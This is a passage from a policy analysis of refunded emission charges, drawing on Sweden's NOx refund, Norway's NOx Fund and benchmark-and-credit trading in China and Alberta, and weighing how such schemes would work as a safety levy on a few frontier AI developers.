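A scheme with a group-average pivot might cover five developers of equal size, each of which can buy a safeguard for $60 million that lowers its charge by $100 million a year. If only one developer buys it, that developer's refund falls by $20 million, a fifth of the reduction in its charge, so it saves $80 million and gains $20 million after paying for the safeguard. It would gain the same $20 million if the other four had already bought the safeguard, so each developer does best by buying it regardless of what the others do.

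But if all five firms buy, each one's charge and refund both fall by $100 million, and each has spent $60 million without changing its net payment. All five would be better off if they agreed not to buy. The scheme works only if they don't make such an agreement or don't keep it.

Firms that fully coordinate behave like one firm with a share of 100 percent, so their incentive is zero. Two firms with shares of 20 and 40 percent that coordinate behave like one with 60 percent and keep 40 percent of the incentive, as they would after a merger. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner describe a version in which all the firms bargain with an outside supplier of cleaning technology, and either all of them adopt it or none does. If the technology works equally well for every firm, adopting it doesn't change their net refunds, so the charge gives them no extra reason to buy it.

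Several hundred Swedish plants in seven industries would have found it hard to organise this. Five or ten AI developers would find it easier, particularly if the regulator published their scores each year, because they could then see who had broken the agreement. An explicit deal to hold back safeguards would probably break competition law. But developers also have good reasons to discuss safety standards, and if they jointly decided that a safeguard was "not yet practical", a regulator could not easily tell whether that was an honest technical judgment.

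### Keeping a good method secret

The refund also discourages firms from sharing what they learn. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner model a firm that invents a better way to cut emissions and can license it to the others. Under a plain tax, the inventor gains from its own lower costs and from the licence fees. Under a refunded charge, it gains both but loses part of its refund, because the other firms now pay less in charges and there is less to refund.

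This loss remains in a large group, whereas the effect of the inventor's own cleaning on the refund disappears. If a new technique cuts the emissions of all Swedish plants by 10 percent, the refund per megawatt-hour falls by about 10 percent for every plant, including the inventor. At the 2024 refund of 8.61 SEK, a plant that delivers 300,000 MWh would lose about 258,000 SEK a year in refunds.

A patent solves most of the problem, since the inventor can charge a licence fee that covers the loss from sharing. Trimming, which gave Swedish plants their cheapest reductions, is too vague to patent, so a plant that shared a new trimming method could not charge for it and would bear the loss. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner think this may have mattered in Sweden, but that is an inference from the model, and a plant that kept a method secret would leave little trace in the data.

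How quickly firms adopt an available technology is a separate question from whether firms share it. Coria and Mohlin (2017) find in *On Refunding of Emission Taxes and Technology Diffusion* that refunding can speed up adoption if no firm can influence the size of its own refund. When firms can influence it, as a few large developers could, the technology might spread faster or slower than under an ordinary tax.

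For AI, the effect on sharing could be much larger. Frontier developers now publish some of their safety research, such as ways to train models to refuse dangerous requests or to find out what a model is computing internally. Suppose again that there are five equal developers, each scored by the share of dangerous requests that get past its filters. Each pays $10 million for every percentage point its score is above the average, or receives $10 million for every point below. One developer finds a method that lowers its score by 4 points.

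| | Gain under a plain tax | Gain with a group-average pivot |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the method secret | $40 million | $32 million |
| It publishes, and all five use the method | $40 million | 0 |

Publishing a safety method does not raise a developer's payments under a tax, but under the refunded levy the developer loses the whole reward for having found it.

Developers also publish for other reasons. Papers help them recruit researchers, who often want credit for their work. Customers and governments look for evidence that a company takes safety seriously, and raters such as the Future of Life Institute reward openness. A serious accident at one company could also bring strict rules for all of them, so each has some interest in its rivals' safeguards. A loss of $32 million looks too small to outweigh these motives for companies with revenues in the tens of billions.

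This reassurance has a weakness, because the money at stake in publishing is also what is meant to make the developer improve. A levy too small to discourage publication would probably also be too small to change how much developers spend on safeguards. Raising the rate tenfold would make both effects ten times as strong.

Developers would most likely still publish some of their work. A developer gets credit for a paper with a new idea, but very little for telling rivals which of 50 training settings worked, so developers would stop sharing those practical details first. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner note that firms competing in the same market already have a commercial reason to guard such details. That reason exists under a tax too, and the refund would add to it.

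University researchers, independent testers and companies that sell filters are outside the group that pays the levy and receives refunds, so they lose nothing by publishing. In Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner's model, an outside supplier can sell a new technology for about the same price under a refunded charge as under a tax, provided there are many small buyers acting separately. A regulator worried about secrecy could use part of the fund to pay such outsiders for research that they must publish.

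### When the refund corrects a second problem

In an industry with few firms, the refund's subsidy to output can be useful, though economists usually count it as a defect. Firms with market power produce less than they would under strong competition, because a smaller supply keeps the price up. A pollution tax cuts their output further, and the refund offsets that cut.

Gersbach and Requate (2004), in *Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes*, prove that a tax combined with a refund can produce the ideal outcome and pay for itself if the harm from the pollution is greater than the distortion from market power. The proof assumes identical firms. They find the refund harmful under perfect competition, where there is no shortage of output to correct.

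The best net charge on one more unit of a service is roughly the harm it does minus the mark-up, which is the amount by which market power holds the price above the firm's cost. If the harm is $3 and the mark-up is $1, the best net charge is $2, so the government charges $3, returns $1 and has money left over. If the harm is $1 and the mark-up is $3, the best policy is a net subsidy of $2, which the charge can't fund. A full refund suits neither case, because it brings the average firm's net charge to zero, which is right only if the harm and the mark-up are equal.

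An earlier version, *Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes* (2000), finds that a refund rule meant to work in every case must rise linearly with market share. Such a rule can achieve the ideal outcome if pollution is proportional to output and firms compete by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition). If firms can also clean up in the short run, a refund based on market share gives only a second-best result. In Gersbach and Requate's 2004 version, reaching the ideal requires a refund that also depends on each firm's share of investment in cleaner technology. An AI regulator using this kind of refund would have to measure investment in safety, which developers can inflate by relabelling other work.

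Fischer asks a narrower question. She takes it as settled that the government will return the money and compares two ways to do it:

- a refund by share of output, as in Sweden
- a fixed amount per unit of output, set so that payments and refunds balance

Her main model has two Cournot competitors with the same cleaning costs but possibly different production costs. At the same charge, the Swedish type of scheme leads to more output and pollution than the fixed refund. Two identical firms each have half the market and face half the charge, so the government can restore the full incentive by doubling the rate. When the firms differ, no single rate can do this. Even at a rate high enough to reach the same average emission intensity, total output and emissions stay higher than with the fixed refund, and cleaning costs more. The journal version, *Market power and output-based refunding of environmental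 policy revenues* (Fischer 2011), finds that overall costs also rise.

A developer builds many of its safeguards before it knows how much it will sell, and this timing changes the result a little. In Fischer's model, if two identical firms choose their emission intensity before competing for customers, each cleans until removing the next kilogram costs 9/16 of the charge (about 56 percent), compared with 50 percent if they choose intensity and output together. The firms have an extra reason to clean because a cleaner firm competes with a better net refund. Fischer expects this timing to help firms with more than a third of the market and work against smaller ones, though she calls the results for unequal firms ambiguous.

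Neither theory fits AI developers closely. Developers differ greatly in size and products, new ones can enter, and it is not clear that they hold back output. A developer that sells below cost to win customers is expanding output, so a subsidy to that output would correct nothing. The market-power case for refunding also requires harm to rise with output, and the harm from theft of a model's weights does not. Fischer's finding about incentives requires fewer assumptions, because the factor 1 − s follows from the refund rule alone.

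### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Does a large firm face the full rate? | Does sharing a method still cost refund? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot fixed in advance | Yes, until the next revision | No, until the next revision | The fund can run short |
| Higher rate | Only if all shares are equal | Yes, and more | Small firms pay too much |
| Pivot at the average of the other firms | Yes | Yes | Payments balance only if firms are the same size |
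| Refund of a fixed sum, based on past output | Yes | No | Newcomers get nothing |
| Wider group of payers | Nearly | Yes | Firms become harder to compare |
| Compulsory publication | No | The firm has no choice | Little reward for improving |

If the pivot is fixed in advance, a firm's own score no longer affects it, so the firm saves the full t on each unit. Each of the five developers would gain $40 million from the safeguard that cost it $60 million and saved it $100 million, even if all of them bought it. They would therefore gain nothing by agreeing to hold back. Fischer prefers a fixed refund when market shares are large, but adds that firms may not treat it as fixed if they know the government will adjust it to balance the budget. A developer with 40 percent of output would then expect the next pivot to reflect 40 percent of its improvement. Setting a timetable for the pivot years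 ahead would reduce that worry.

The fixed pivot exposes the fund to deficits like the French ones. The earlier compromise, which sets the pivot at the group average or a fixed standard, whichever is lower, protects the fund but weakens the incentive again whenever the average is below the standard.

Raising the rate is simple, but it overcorrects for smaller developers. To give a developer with 40 percent of output the full incentive, the regulator would have to multiply the rate by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A developer with 5 percent of output would then face 158 percent of the intended rate.

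A regulator could instead compare each developer with the average of the others. This gives every firm the full incentive to lower its own score, because its score no longer affects its own pivot. But it makes secrecy slightly more attractive. In the example with five developers, publishing the method would cost $40 million instead of $32 million. The fund would also run a deficit whenever the largest developers scored well.

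Basing refunds on something a firm can't influence preserves its full incentive to reduce its charge only if the refund is a fixed sum. Sterner and Höglund show that firms keep the full incentive when the government gives each a set number of pollution permits, for example according to its past emissions. But suppose the regulator uses past output to fix a developer's share of the pot at 40 percent and lets the pot vary. Each dollar the developer saves on the charge still reduces its refund by 40 cents, so it still has only 60 percent of the full incentive. To avoid this, the regulator has to promise a sum in dollars before it knows how much it will collect. Past output is also a poor guide in a young industry, where a company that sold almost nothing two years ago may now be one of the largest.

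Hagem, Hoel and Sterner find that refunds based on output and refunds based on cleanup spending both lead firms to spend too much on cleaning technology and to cut output too little. *Refunding Emissions Taxes* (Bontems, 2018) combines the two, with a fee on emissions and separate subsidies or taxes on output and on cleaning. With identical firms, the combination can reproduce the output and emissions of an ordinary tax while returning the money. With different firms, the regulator has to set an individual output subsidy for each one. That would be impractical for 400 boilers but conceivable for nine developers, if the regulator knew what safeguards cost each of them. The developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate those costs. Bontems also assumes a competitive industry, so his result does not show that the combination would work with firms large enough to affect their own refunds.

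Sweden's scheme covered many industries, and Fischer credits that breadth with avoiding the problem. If other AI companies brought the group's revenue from $180 billion to $360 billion, OpenAI's share would fall from 39 to 19 percent and its incentive would rise from 61 to 81 percent. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner name two conditions for a refunded charge to work well, a single measure of output and small shares for every firm, and Sweden met both. Adding enough AI companies to make every share small would make it harder to find a single measure of output. A company that adapts a small model to sort invoices has little in common with one that trains a frontier model. It would look very safe on any test of dangerous requests, so it would collect rebates for risks it never posed.

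Heimvik notes that refund schemes can draw too many firms into a market, so the refund could also attract new frontier developers. With more developers, each would receive a smaller share of the refund and have a stronger incentive to reduce risk, but more companies would be building dangerous models.

Compulsory publication deals directly with secrecy, but if the pivot is the group average, it can remove the reward for inventing a method. If every developer must publish at once and the rest copy the method, nobody's net payment changes and the inventor earns nothing for the work. The regulator could let developers keep a method secret for a year, which would preserve one year's gain, or pay a prize from the fund. Some details would also help attackers get around the filters. The regulator could let developers share those only with one another and with official testers, but it would have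 to judge which claims of secrecy were genuine. It would also have trouble noticing small adjustments that nobody wrote down.

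## Letting industry collect and spend the money: Norway's NOx Fund

In Sweden a state agency collects the charge on nitrogen oxides and pays it back. Norway has taxed the same pollutant since 2007, but nearly all the companies covered by the tax instead pay a lower charge into a fund run by their own trade associations. The fund spends the money on equipment that cuts emissions. The state keeps the tax in reserve in case the companies together emit too much.

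### From tax to fund

The tax began on 1 January 2007 at 15 Norwegian kroner (NOK) per kilogram. It covers large ship engines, large boilers and turbines, and gas flares, which produce about 55 percent of Norway's nitrogen oxides, according to Heimvik. Parliament exempted any source covered by an agreement with the state to cut emissions. Business organisations proposed the fund in response to the tax, and 14 of them signed the first agreement in May 2008.

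The current version is the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Environmental Agreement Concerning Reduction of NOx Emissions for the Period 2018–2025* (2017). It works as follows:

1. A company signs up with the fund and receives a certificate that exempts it from the tax.
2. It pays the fund for each kilogram it emits, at a rate that the fund's board decides.
3. The fund gives grants for measures that reduce emissions.
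4. The business organisations promise the state that total emissions will stay under a ceiling.
5. If they exceed the ceiling by too much, every member owes some or all of the tax.

The state can inspect the fund's accounts, but it has no seat on the board and can't give the fund instructions.

The fund charged oil and gas producers 11 NOK per kilogram of NOx and everyone else, including shipping, 4 NOK, according to *Emission reductions through the Norwegian NOx Fund*, a presentation from about 2016 by Johnsen, the fund's managing director. Johnsen gives the state tax as 19 NOK per kilogram, probably an older rate, since the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *NOx tax exemption for 2018–2025* (2018) gives 21.17 NOK for 2016. The fund's 861 members paid in about 650 million NOK a year. The exemption from the tax saved companies an estimated 1,750 million NOK in 2016, so they paid the fund a little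 over a third of what the tax would have cost them.

The tax has risen by about 3 percent a year since 2007, to 26.94 NOK, while Sweden left its charge unchanged for sixteen years. Few companies notice the increase because most emissions are exempt. Finansdepartementet's *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX* (2026), a consultation paper from the finance ministry, forecasts that the tax will raise about 46 million NOK in 2026. It estimates the value of the exemption at 1,710 million NOK for 2025, so the state gives up about 97 percent of the potential revenue.

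### Paying for equipment

According to Johnsen's presentation, the fund offered 100 NOK for each kilogram of emissions cut by catalytic exhaust cleaning, 300 NOK for batteries and 200 NOK for other technologies. Heimvik explains that the rate applies to the yearly cut, so a measure that lasts ten years costs the fund 10 to 30 NOK per kilogram avoided, ignoring interest. Grants could cover at most 80 percent of the investment, a limit that was down to 70 percent by 2019.

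Johnsen gives the example of the cargo ship *Høydal*. Running it on liquefied natural gas (LNG) instead of diesel cost an extra 29 million NOK and cut emissions by 90 tonnes. The fund paid 80 percent of the extra cost. The table compares the owner's position under the tax alone, at 19 NOK, and under the fund, at 4 NOK. It treats the 90 tonnes as a yearly cut and leaves out interest and the difference in fuel prices.

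| | State tax alone | Fund charge and grant |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's share of the extra cost | 29 million NOK | 5.8 million NOK |
| Yearly saving on 90 tonnes | 1.71 million NOK | 0.36 million NOK |
| Years to recover the cost | 17 | 16 |

The owner has about the same incentive to buy the equipment in both cases, although the fund's charge is only about a fifth of the tax. The fund also spares the owner most of the upfront cost and most of the tax on remaining emissions.

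*Høydal* fits a general result from *Mechanism design for refunding emissions payment*, a Statistics Norway discussion paper. The paper shows that a scheme that refunds spending on equipment can reach a given emission target with a lower charge than an ordinary tax, while one that refunds by output needs a higher charge.

The drawback is that grants favour equipment over other ways of cutting emissions. Suppose a ferry company can buy equipment that costs 30 NOK per kilogram of emissions avoided, the fund pays two-thirds, and the charge is 10 NOK per kilogram. The company pays 10 NOK and saves 10 NOK in charges, so the equipment is just worth buying. Cancelling a half-empty sailing would cost the company 15 NOK per kilogram in lost profit but also save only 10 NOK, so the ferry keeps sailing. The country then spends 30 NOK to avoid a kilogram of emissions that it could have avoided for 15.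 Hagem, Holtsmark and Sterner, in *Mechanism design for refunding emissions payment*, note that policymakers may welcome this bias if they want to avoid shrinking the industry.

### What would the company have done anyway?

Heimvik models a version that avoids this bias by paying for the emission cut itself, however the company achieves it. If M is the group's emissions, M₀ is what the group would have emitted without any measures, and τ is the tax that would reach the same target, then

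charge per kilogram emitted = τ × (1 − M/M₀)

refund per kilogram cut = τ × M/M₀

If the tax is 20 NOK per kilogram and a group that would have emitted 100,000 tonnes emits 75,000, the charge is 5 NOK per kilogram. It raises 375 million NOK, exactly enough to refund 15 NOK for each kilogram of the 25,000 tonnes cut. A company that removes one more kilogram saves 5 NOK and receives 15, so its incentive to cut is the same as under the full 20 NOK tax.

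The formula depends on M₀, which nobody can measure because it describes emissions that never happened. Heimvik's model assumes that M₀ is known and constant. But a shipowner might have been about to replace a thirty-year-old engine anyway. If the new engine emits 10 tonnes less a year, the fund pays 150,000 NOK for a cut that would have happened without the payment, and the owner has a financial incentive to say that the old engine could have run for years more.

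The fund's rules limit this problem. The fund pays only after someone has verified the installed equipment, covers only part of the cost, and doesn't support work that began before the company joined. With these rules, the fund can tell that the equipment is new and works, but not whether the company would have bought it anyway. Sweden's agency doesn't face this question, because it needs to know only how much each plant emitted and how much energy it delivered.

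Grants also change who gains. Suppose two shipping companies each pay 4 NOK per kilogram of NOx. The first emits 200 tonnes a year and can halve that, so it pays 800,000 NOK a year and can get a grant of up to 20 million. The second cut its emissions before the fund existed. It emits 100 tonnes a year, pays 400,000 NOK and has little left to seek a grant for. Sweden's refund would favour the second company.

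An AI fund of this kind would pay mostly for safeguards at the developers that had done least, partly with money from developers that had already invested in them. That could still be a good use of the money, because people who want help with a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

### The ceiling and the penalty

Until 2017 the business organisations had to show that specific projects had cut emissions by an agreed amount. Since 2018 they have had to keep total emissions under a ceiling for each two-year period. The state therefore no longer has to judge what each project achieved, and the industry is also responsible for emissions from growth in activity. What companies would have emitted without the agreement still matters when the two sides negotiate the ceiling, because a ceiling above that level requires no cuts.

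Klima- og miljødepartementet's *Tillegg for perioden 2026-2027 til Miljøavtale om reduksjon av NOX-utslipp* (2022), the supplement that extended the agreement to the end of 2027, lists the ceilings:

| Period | Ceiling (tonnes) | Yearly average (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 202,510 | 101,255 |
| 2020–2021 | 192,510 | 96,255 |
| 2022–2023 | 182,510 | 91,255 |
| 2024–2025 | 172,510 | 86,255 |
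| 2026–2027 | 161,000 | 80,500 |

The first four ceilings are higher than those in the text the parties signed in 2017. That text assumed that the covered sources had emitted 97,000 tonnes in 2016, and required the ministry to adjust the ceilings if a check of the data gave a different figure. The check gave 102,255 tonnes, so the ministry raised the ceilings by 5,255 tonnes per year. This kept the change in measurements from rewarding or punishing anybody.

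If emissions exceed the ceiling, members owe tax on everything they emitted in both years, at

rate owed = 15 × percentage over the ceiling × ordinary tax rate

Members owe 60 percent of the tax if the excess is 4 percent, and the full tax from about 6.7 percent. Up to 2025 the penalty began only when the excess passed 3 percent, so members owed nothing at exactly 3 percent and 45 percent of the tax just above it. For 2026–2027, the last period, any excess triggers the penalty. If the excess is more than 5 percent, either side can end the agreement.

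The penalty is collective, so a company that has cut its own emissions pays the same rate as one that hasn't. Its effect on each company depends heavily on size. Suppose the ceiling is 100,000 tonnes, actual emissions are 102,000 and the tax is 20 NOK, so members owe 30 percent of it:

- A company that emits 40,000 tonnes owes 240 million NOK. If it cuts 1,000 tonnes, the excess halves and its bill falls to 117 million, a saving of 123 NOK per kilogram.
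- A company that emits 1,000 tonnes owes 6 million NOK. If it cuts 100 tonnes, its bill falls to about 5.1 million, a saving of about 9 NOK per kilogram.

This penalty gives firms with a large share of emissions a stronger incentive to cut them, at least while the total is just over the ceiling, whereas Sweden's refund weakens the incentive for firms with a large share of output. A handful of AI developers would therefore feel a collective penalty much more than hundreds of shipowners do, though each might still wait for the others to act first.

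### What the fund has achieved

By about 2016 the fund had supported 910 projects, 650 of them complete, with grants of around 5 billion NOK. Of that money, 42 percent went to LNG-fuelled ships. Apart from ferries, only three ships in Norway ran on LNG in 2008, and by the time of Johnsen's presentation the fund had backed 70.

Offshore Norge (2026), the oil and gas companies' association, says that the projects have together cut emissions by about 70,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 2.4 million tonnes of CO2. National statistics in the finance ministry's paper allow a rough check:

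| Source | Does the tax cover it? | Emissions in 2024 (tonnes) | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | No | 19,444 | −58% |
| Domestic shipping | Larger ships | 21,252 | −48% |
| Oil and gas | Yes | 32,909 | −33% |
| Industry and mining | Energy production only | 12,920 | −25% |
| Fishing | Larger vessels | 5,546 | −22% |
| Domestic aviation | Yes | 5,097 | −9% |

Emissions fell by about 43,000 tonnes across the five sources that the tax wholly or partly covers. This is consistent with the 70,000 tonnes, which counts projects since 2008 and may include cuts that growth in activity has since offset. But the 70,000 tonnes is a total for the projects, not an estimate of what the fund caused, and some of the cuts might have happened without it, since emissions fell most steeply in road traffic, which neither the tax nor the fund covers.

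### Who checks the fund

Each year the Norwegian Tax Administration sends the Norwegian Environment Agency the emission figures from the companies' tax reports. The fund reports on its projects, but the agency decides whether the members have kept to the ceiling.

The exemption is also state aid, because the state gives up revenue. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which polices such aid in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, therefore has to approve it. Companies that escape an environmental tax completely must commit to goals at least equivalent to paying 20 percent of it. The state must also negotiate the targets and a timetable, an independent party must monitor them regularly, and the agreement must include periodic revision and effective penalties. The authority applied these further conditions again in its *Prolongation of the temporary NOx tax exemption* (2024).

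Both decisions accepted that the tax alone would not lead to enough investment, because cutting emissions often cost more than it saved. In the 2024 case, Norway also ruled out emissions trading because a few large emitters might have been able to control the price.

The fund commissioned much of the economic evidence, including two reports from the consultancy Vista Analyse that the authority relied on in 2018. One found that a tax of 60 NOK would halve operating profits in fishing. The other found that the existing tax had a limited effect on costs in offshore oil and gas, although the authority noted that the industry's profits had since fallen. Offshore oil and gas now accounts for half the value of the exemption. Vista Analyse's *Consequences of increased NOx tax as an alternative to extended environmental agreement* (2024) announced an update, again for the fund, to support its negotiations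 with the state.

### The proposal to abolish the tax

In April 2026 the finance ministry asked whether Norway still needs the NOx tax. KPMG's *Norway* (2026) gives 10 July as the deadline for replies. Norway's NOx emissions in 2024 were 42.7 percent below their 2005 level, while the required cut was 23 percent. The ministry expects a new limit of about 99,000 tonnes from 2030 and projects emissions of 91,200 tonnes for that year. It suggested ending the tax on 1 January 2028, when the agreement with industry expires, or two years later. Parliament would have to approve.

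Norsk Industri's *Kvittering på innsendt svar på Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften* (2026) asks the government to keep the tax until 2030 if the agreement is extended through 2028 and 2029, and Offshore Norge asks for the same. Both groups' members benefit from the exemption. Without a tax to avoid, companies would have little reason to pay into the fund that provides the grants.

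Offshore Norge also cites an analysis for the fund in which DNV, a technical consultancy, estimated that cuts of 20,000 tonnes a year would probably lapse without the tax and the agreement. Many operators would probably stop buying the urea that catalytic exhaust cleaning requires, and ships that can burn either LNG or marine gas oil might switch to whichever was cheaper.

The ministry projects that emissions in 2030 will be only 7,800 tonnes below the limit, assuming the tax continues. If DNV is even half right, ending the tax in 2028 would probably push Norway over the limit, though the real margin may be larger because emissions in 2023 and 2024 were lower than projected. The ministry concedes that emissions could rise somewhat. DNV's client has an interest in the answer, but the mechanism is plausible, because a grant pays for the equipment only once and the operator needs a continuing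 reason to run it. An AI developer could likewise use a grant to build a system for monitoring its agents and later run it on only a fraction of their work to save computing costs.

### What a fund run by AI developers would need

| Requirement | Norway | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A state tax that applies if the fund fails | 26.94 NOK per kilogram | None |
| A measurable collective target | Tonnes in each two-year period | None |
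| Independent verification | Tax reports, checked by a state agency | Partial |

The government has to pass a tax before industry sets up a fund. Norwegian companies joined because the fund cost them much less than the tax. Without a tax, an AI fund would depend on donations, and the developers that most needed to improve could stay out. The government could delay the start of the tax to give developers time to negotiate an agreement.

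The target is harder, since AI risk has no common unit to add up across companies. Developers could copy Norway's agreements before 2018 and promise specific measures that an auditor could check, such as outside testing of every new model before release. But the promise would not limit the total risk if developers released twice as many models, and it would bring back the question of what they would have done anyway. That question is harder to answer for AI than for ship engines, because a new engine comes with its own invoice, while the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is often part of the training that makes it useful to customers.

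Some verification already exists. Outside groups such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute test frontier models, and since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to send a state office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But those summaries describe the developers' own assessments and, unlike Norwegian tax reports, contain no figure that the state could compare with a collective target.

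An AI fund would need an independent body to decide on membership and grants. In Norway, a company that loses its certificate owes the tax from that day, and it can't contest the withdrawal with the tax authorities. That may be tolerable among 861 ferry operators, fishing companies and oil producers. But in a fund with nine members that compete for the same customers, the largest developers could expel a rival or refuse it grants.

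## Trading credits against a benchmark

Norway's fund needs a board to set charges and approve grants, but a tradable performance standard needs no fund. The regulator sets a required emission intensity, called the benchmark. Firms below the benchmark earn credits, which firms above it have to buy. Economists call this benchmark-and-credit pricing, and Canadian governments call it output-based pricing.

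### Two plants and a price

1. The regulator sets the benchmark, for example 300 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per GWh.
2. Each plant multiplies the benchmark by its output for the year, which gives the amount it may emit.
3. A plant that emitted less receives one credit for each kilogram of the difference.
4. A plant that emitted more has to hand in one credit for each kilogram of the excess.
5. The credit price rises or falls until firms want to buy as many credits as others want to sell.

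Plants A and B each deliver 100 GWh, so each may emit 30,000 kilograms. A emits 25,000 and has no cheap way to go lower. B would emit 45,000 if it did nothing. B can remove its first kilogram for almost nothing, but the cost of each further kilogram rises steadily, reaching 40 SEK for the 10,000th.

B is 15,000 kilograms over the benchmark, and A has only 5,000 credits to sell, so B has to remove the other 10,000 kilograms itself. Removing the last of those kilograms costs 40 SEK, so B will pay up to 40 SEK for a credit. If there are many plants like A and many like B, the price settles at 40 SEK.

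| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity after cleaning (kg per GWh) | 250 | 350 |
| Credits | sells 5,000 | buys 5,000 |
| Payment at 40 SEK per credit | receives 200,000 SEK | pays 200,000 SEK |
| Feebate with rate 40 and pivot 300 | receives 200,000 SEK | pays 200,000 SEK |

The last two rows match because the two schemes share one formula, with the credit price as the levy rate and the benchmark as the pivot. *Price Limits in a Tradable Performance Standard* (Wang, Pizer and Munnings, 2021) shows that a firm in either scheme pays the price on every kilogram it emits and gets back the price times the benchmark on every unit of output.

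### Which number is certain

The two schemes give different results when the regulator has misjudged the cost of cleaning. The table shows what happens if the 10,000th kilogram at plant B costs half or twice as much as expected.

| Cost of the 10,000th kilogram (SEK) | Credit price (SEK) | Average intensity with trading | Average intensity with a 40 SEK feebate | Feebate fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
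| 20 | 20 | 300 | 250 | loses 400,000 SEK |
| 40 | 40 | 300 | 300 | balances |
| 80 | 80 | 300 | 325 | gains 200,000 SEK |

Trading fixes the average and leaves the price open. If cleaning is expensive, B bears the error, because it pays 400,000 SEK for its credits instead of 200,000, and A pockets the difference. If cleaning is cheap, the price falls and the average still only just meets the benchmark. A feebate fixes the price, so the error shows up in the air or in the state's accounts, as it did in France. (Sweden's moving pivot protects the accounts, but the average is still uncertain.)

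Wang and colleagues compare the two when regulators can't predict costs. A feebate does better if one more tonne does about the same harm however many tonnes there are, as with CO2. If *v* is the standard deviation of the credit price divided by its average, the saving as a share of expected cleaning costs is

v² / (1 + v²)

A price that typically differs from its average by half gives a saving of 20 percent. The estimated saving is about 60 percent for China's carbon market and 20 percent for California's fuel standard. The Chinese figure ranges from 39 to 83 percent depending on the assumed price, so it is a rough guide at best. A standard does better when harm rises steeply with each extra tonne.

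In the simulation of French and American car markets, feebates did better than plain fuel-economy standards, but standards with trading did better than both. The simulation left out uncertainty about costs, which is the source of the feebate's advantage.

### When an intensity standard raises emissions

Like Sweden's refund, the credits subsidise output, in the example by 12,000 SEK for each extra GWh. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) analysed this effect in fuel standards, which limit average carbon per unit of energy. Such a standard taxes every fuel above the limit and subsidises every fuel below it, although the cleaner fuel does damage too. They prove that this can raise total emissions.

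In a small example, dirty plants deliver 100 GWh at 400 kilograms of emissions per GWh, and clean plants deliver 83 GWh at 200. The average is 309, and no plant can lower its own rate. The regulator sets a benchmark of 300. Dirty output falls by 5 GWh and clean output rises by 12, so each group delivers 95 GWh and the average is 300. Total emissions rise from 56,600 to 57,000 kilograms.

If supply and demand are straight lines and the two products have separate markets, emissions rise when

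k₁ × x₁ × (p − x₁) > k₂ × x₂ × (x₂ − p)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the clean and dirty intensities, p is the benchmark, and each k is the change in output for a change of one krona in the tax or subsidy per GWh. The condition can hold because clean output responds much more strongly than dirty output, as in the example, or because the benchmark is lax, which makes the subsidy large and the tax small. If the responses were equal in this example, any benchmark above about 333 would raise emissions, provided the average intensity would exceed the benchmark without the policy.

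For American petrol and ethanol, Holland and colleagues found a rise in emissions unlikely. In one simulation, a 10 percent cut in carbon intensity reduced emissions by 45 percent. Cost was the bigger problem, at $307 to $2,272 per tonne avoided. A version that divided emissions by each firm's past output achieved the same reductions for $60 to $868 per tonne, because firms couldn't earn credits by producing more.

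### China and the forced sale of surplus allowances

China opened the world's largest carbon market in 2021. Each firm gets free allowances equal to a benchmark times its output, then buys or sells allowances to match its actual emissions. The market began with power stations and added steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. It now covers 3,378 large emitters and about 60 percent of national emissions, according to GMK Center's *China increased trading in quotas on its carbon market* (2026).

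LSEG's *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026) reports that the average allowance price fell from 96.02 yuan a tonne in 2024 to 62.36 yuan (roughly 9 dollars) in 2025. Firms had built up surplus allowances, and the government wanted them on the market. Argus Media reports that the government let a power company carry over 10,000 tonnes plus an amount linked to its allowance sales, and companies had to sell the rest or lose it. In November 2025 the ministry gave the newer industries a more generous carry-over limit, and prices for most allowances rose by 6 to 9 percent in a day.

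The government's plan of 2 September 2026 keeps free, intensity-based allocation for steel, cement and aluminium, according to Mysteel. S&P Global has seen unpublished guidance that calls for an absolute cap by 2030.

### How Alberta's credit price collapsed

Alberta, Canada, prices industrial emissions through its Technology Innovation and Emissions Reduction (TIER) system. Facilities filed 528 compliance reports for 2023, according to IETA (2025), an emissions-trading association. A site that misses its benchmark can hand in credits, including offsets from projects outside the system, or pay into a provincial fund at C$95 a tonne. The fund price caps the price of credits because no site would pay more for one. It was due to reach C$170 by 2030, but the province froze it, according to Mondaq's *Alberta Government Indefinitely Freezes Cost of TIER Fund Credits*.

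In late 2025 credits sold for less than C$20. The Canadian Climate Institute's *How to fix Alberta’s broken carbon market* counted 48 million surplus credits, enough for about two and a half years, and blamed rules that created more credits than firms needed. The immediate trigger for the price crash was the province's signal in September that it would let companies earn credits for investments, which would add to the supply, according to Energi Media's *Alberta Weakens Industrial Carbon Price, Just Days After Signing MOU*. A broker told S&P Global that even a much higher fund price would make no difference while cheap credits were so easy to find.

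A project that cuts emissions for C$60 a tonne makes money if credits sell for C$95 but loses money if they sell for C$20. The official price was a poor guide to what a company would earn for beating its benchmark.

Alberta and the federal government agreed in November 2025 to strengthen the system, and by late January credit prices had risen 106 percent, according to S&P Global's *Strong carbon price momentum in Alberta slows as market awaits policy clarity* (2026). A second agreement, in May 2026, set minimum prices for credit transfers starting in 2030. EY (2026) attributes these minimums partly to the glut of credits. Credits issued before the new rule are exempt from it.

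The glut has since grown. Foundation Economics' *2025 Alberta TIER Compliance Results* (2026) puts the shortfall that firms had to cover at 15.9 million tonnes for 2025, down from 20.1 million in 2023, and the stock of unused credits at about 60 million, nearly four years' supply. Benchmarks had tightened by 2 percent a year, but power stations got cleaner faster, and many oil and gas operators left the system after the federal fuel charge ended in April 2025. Prices fell again in August.

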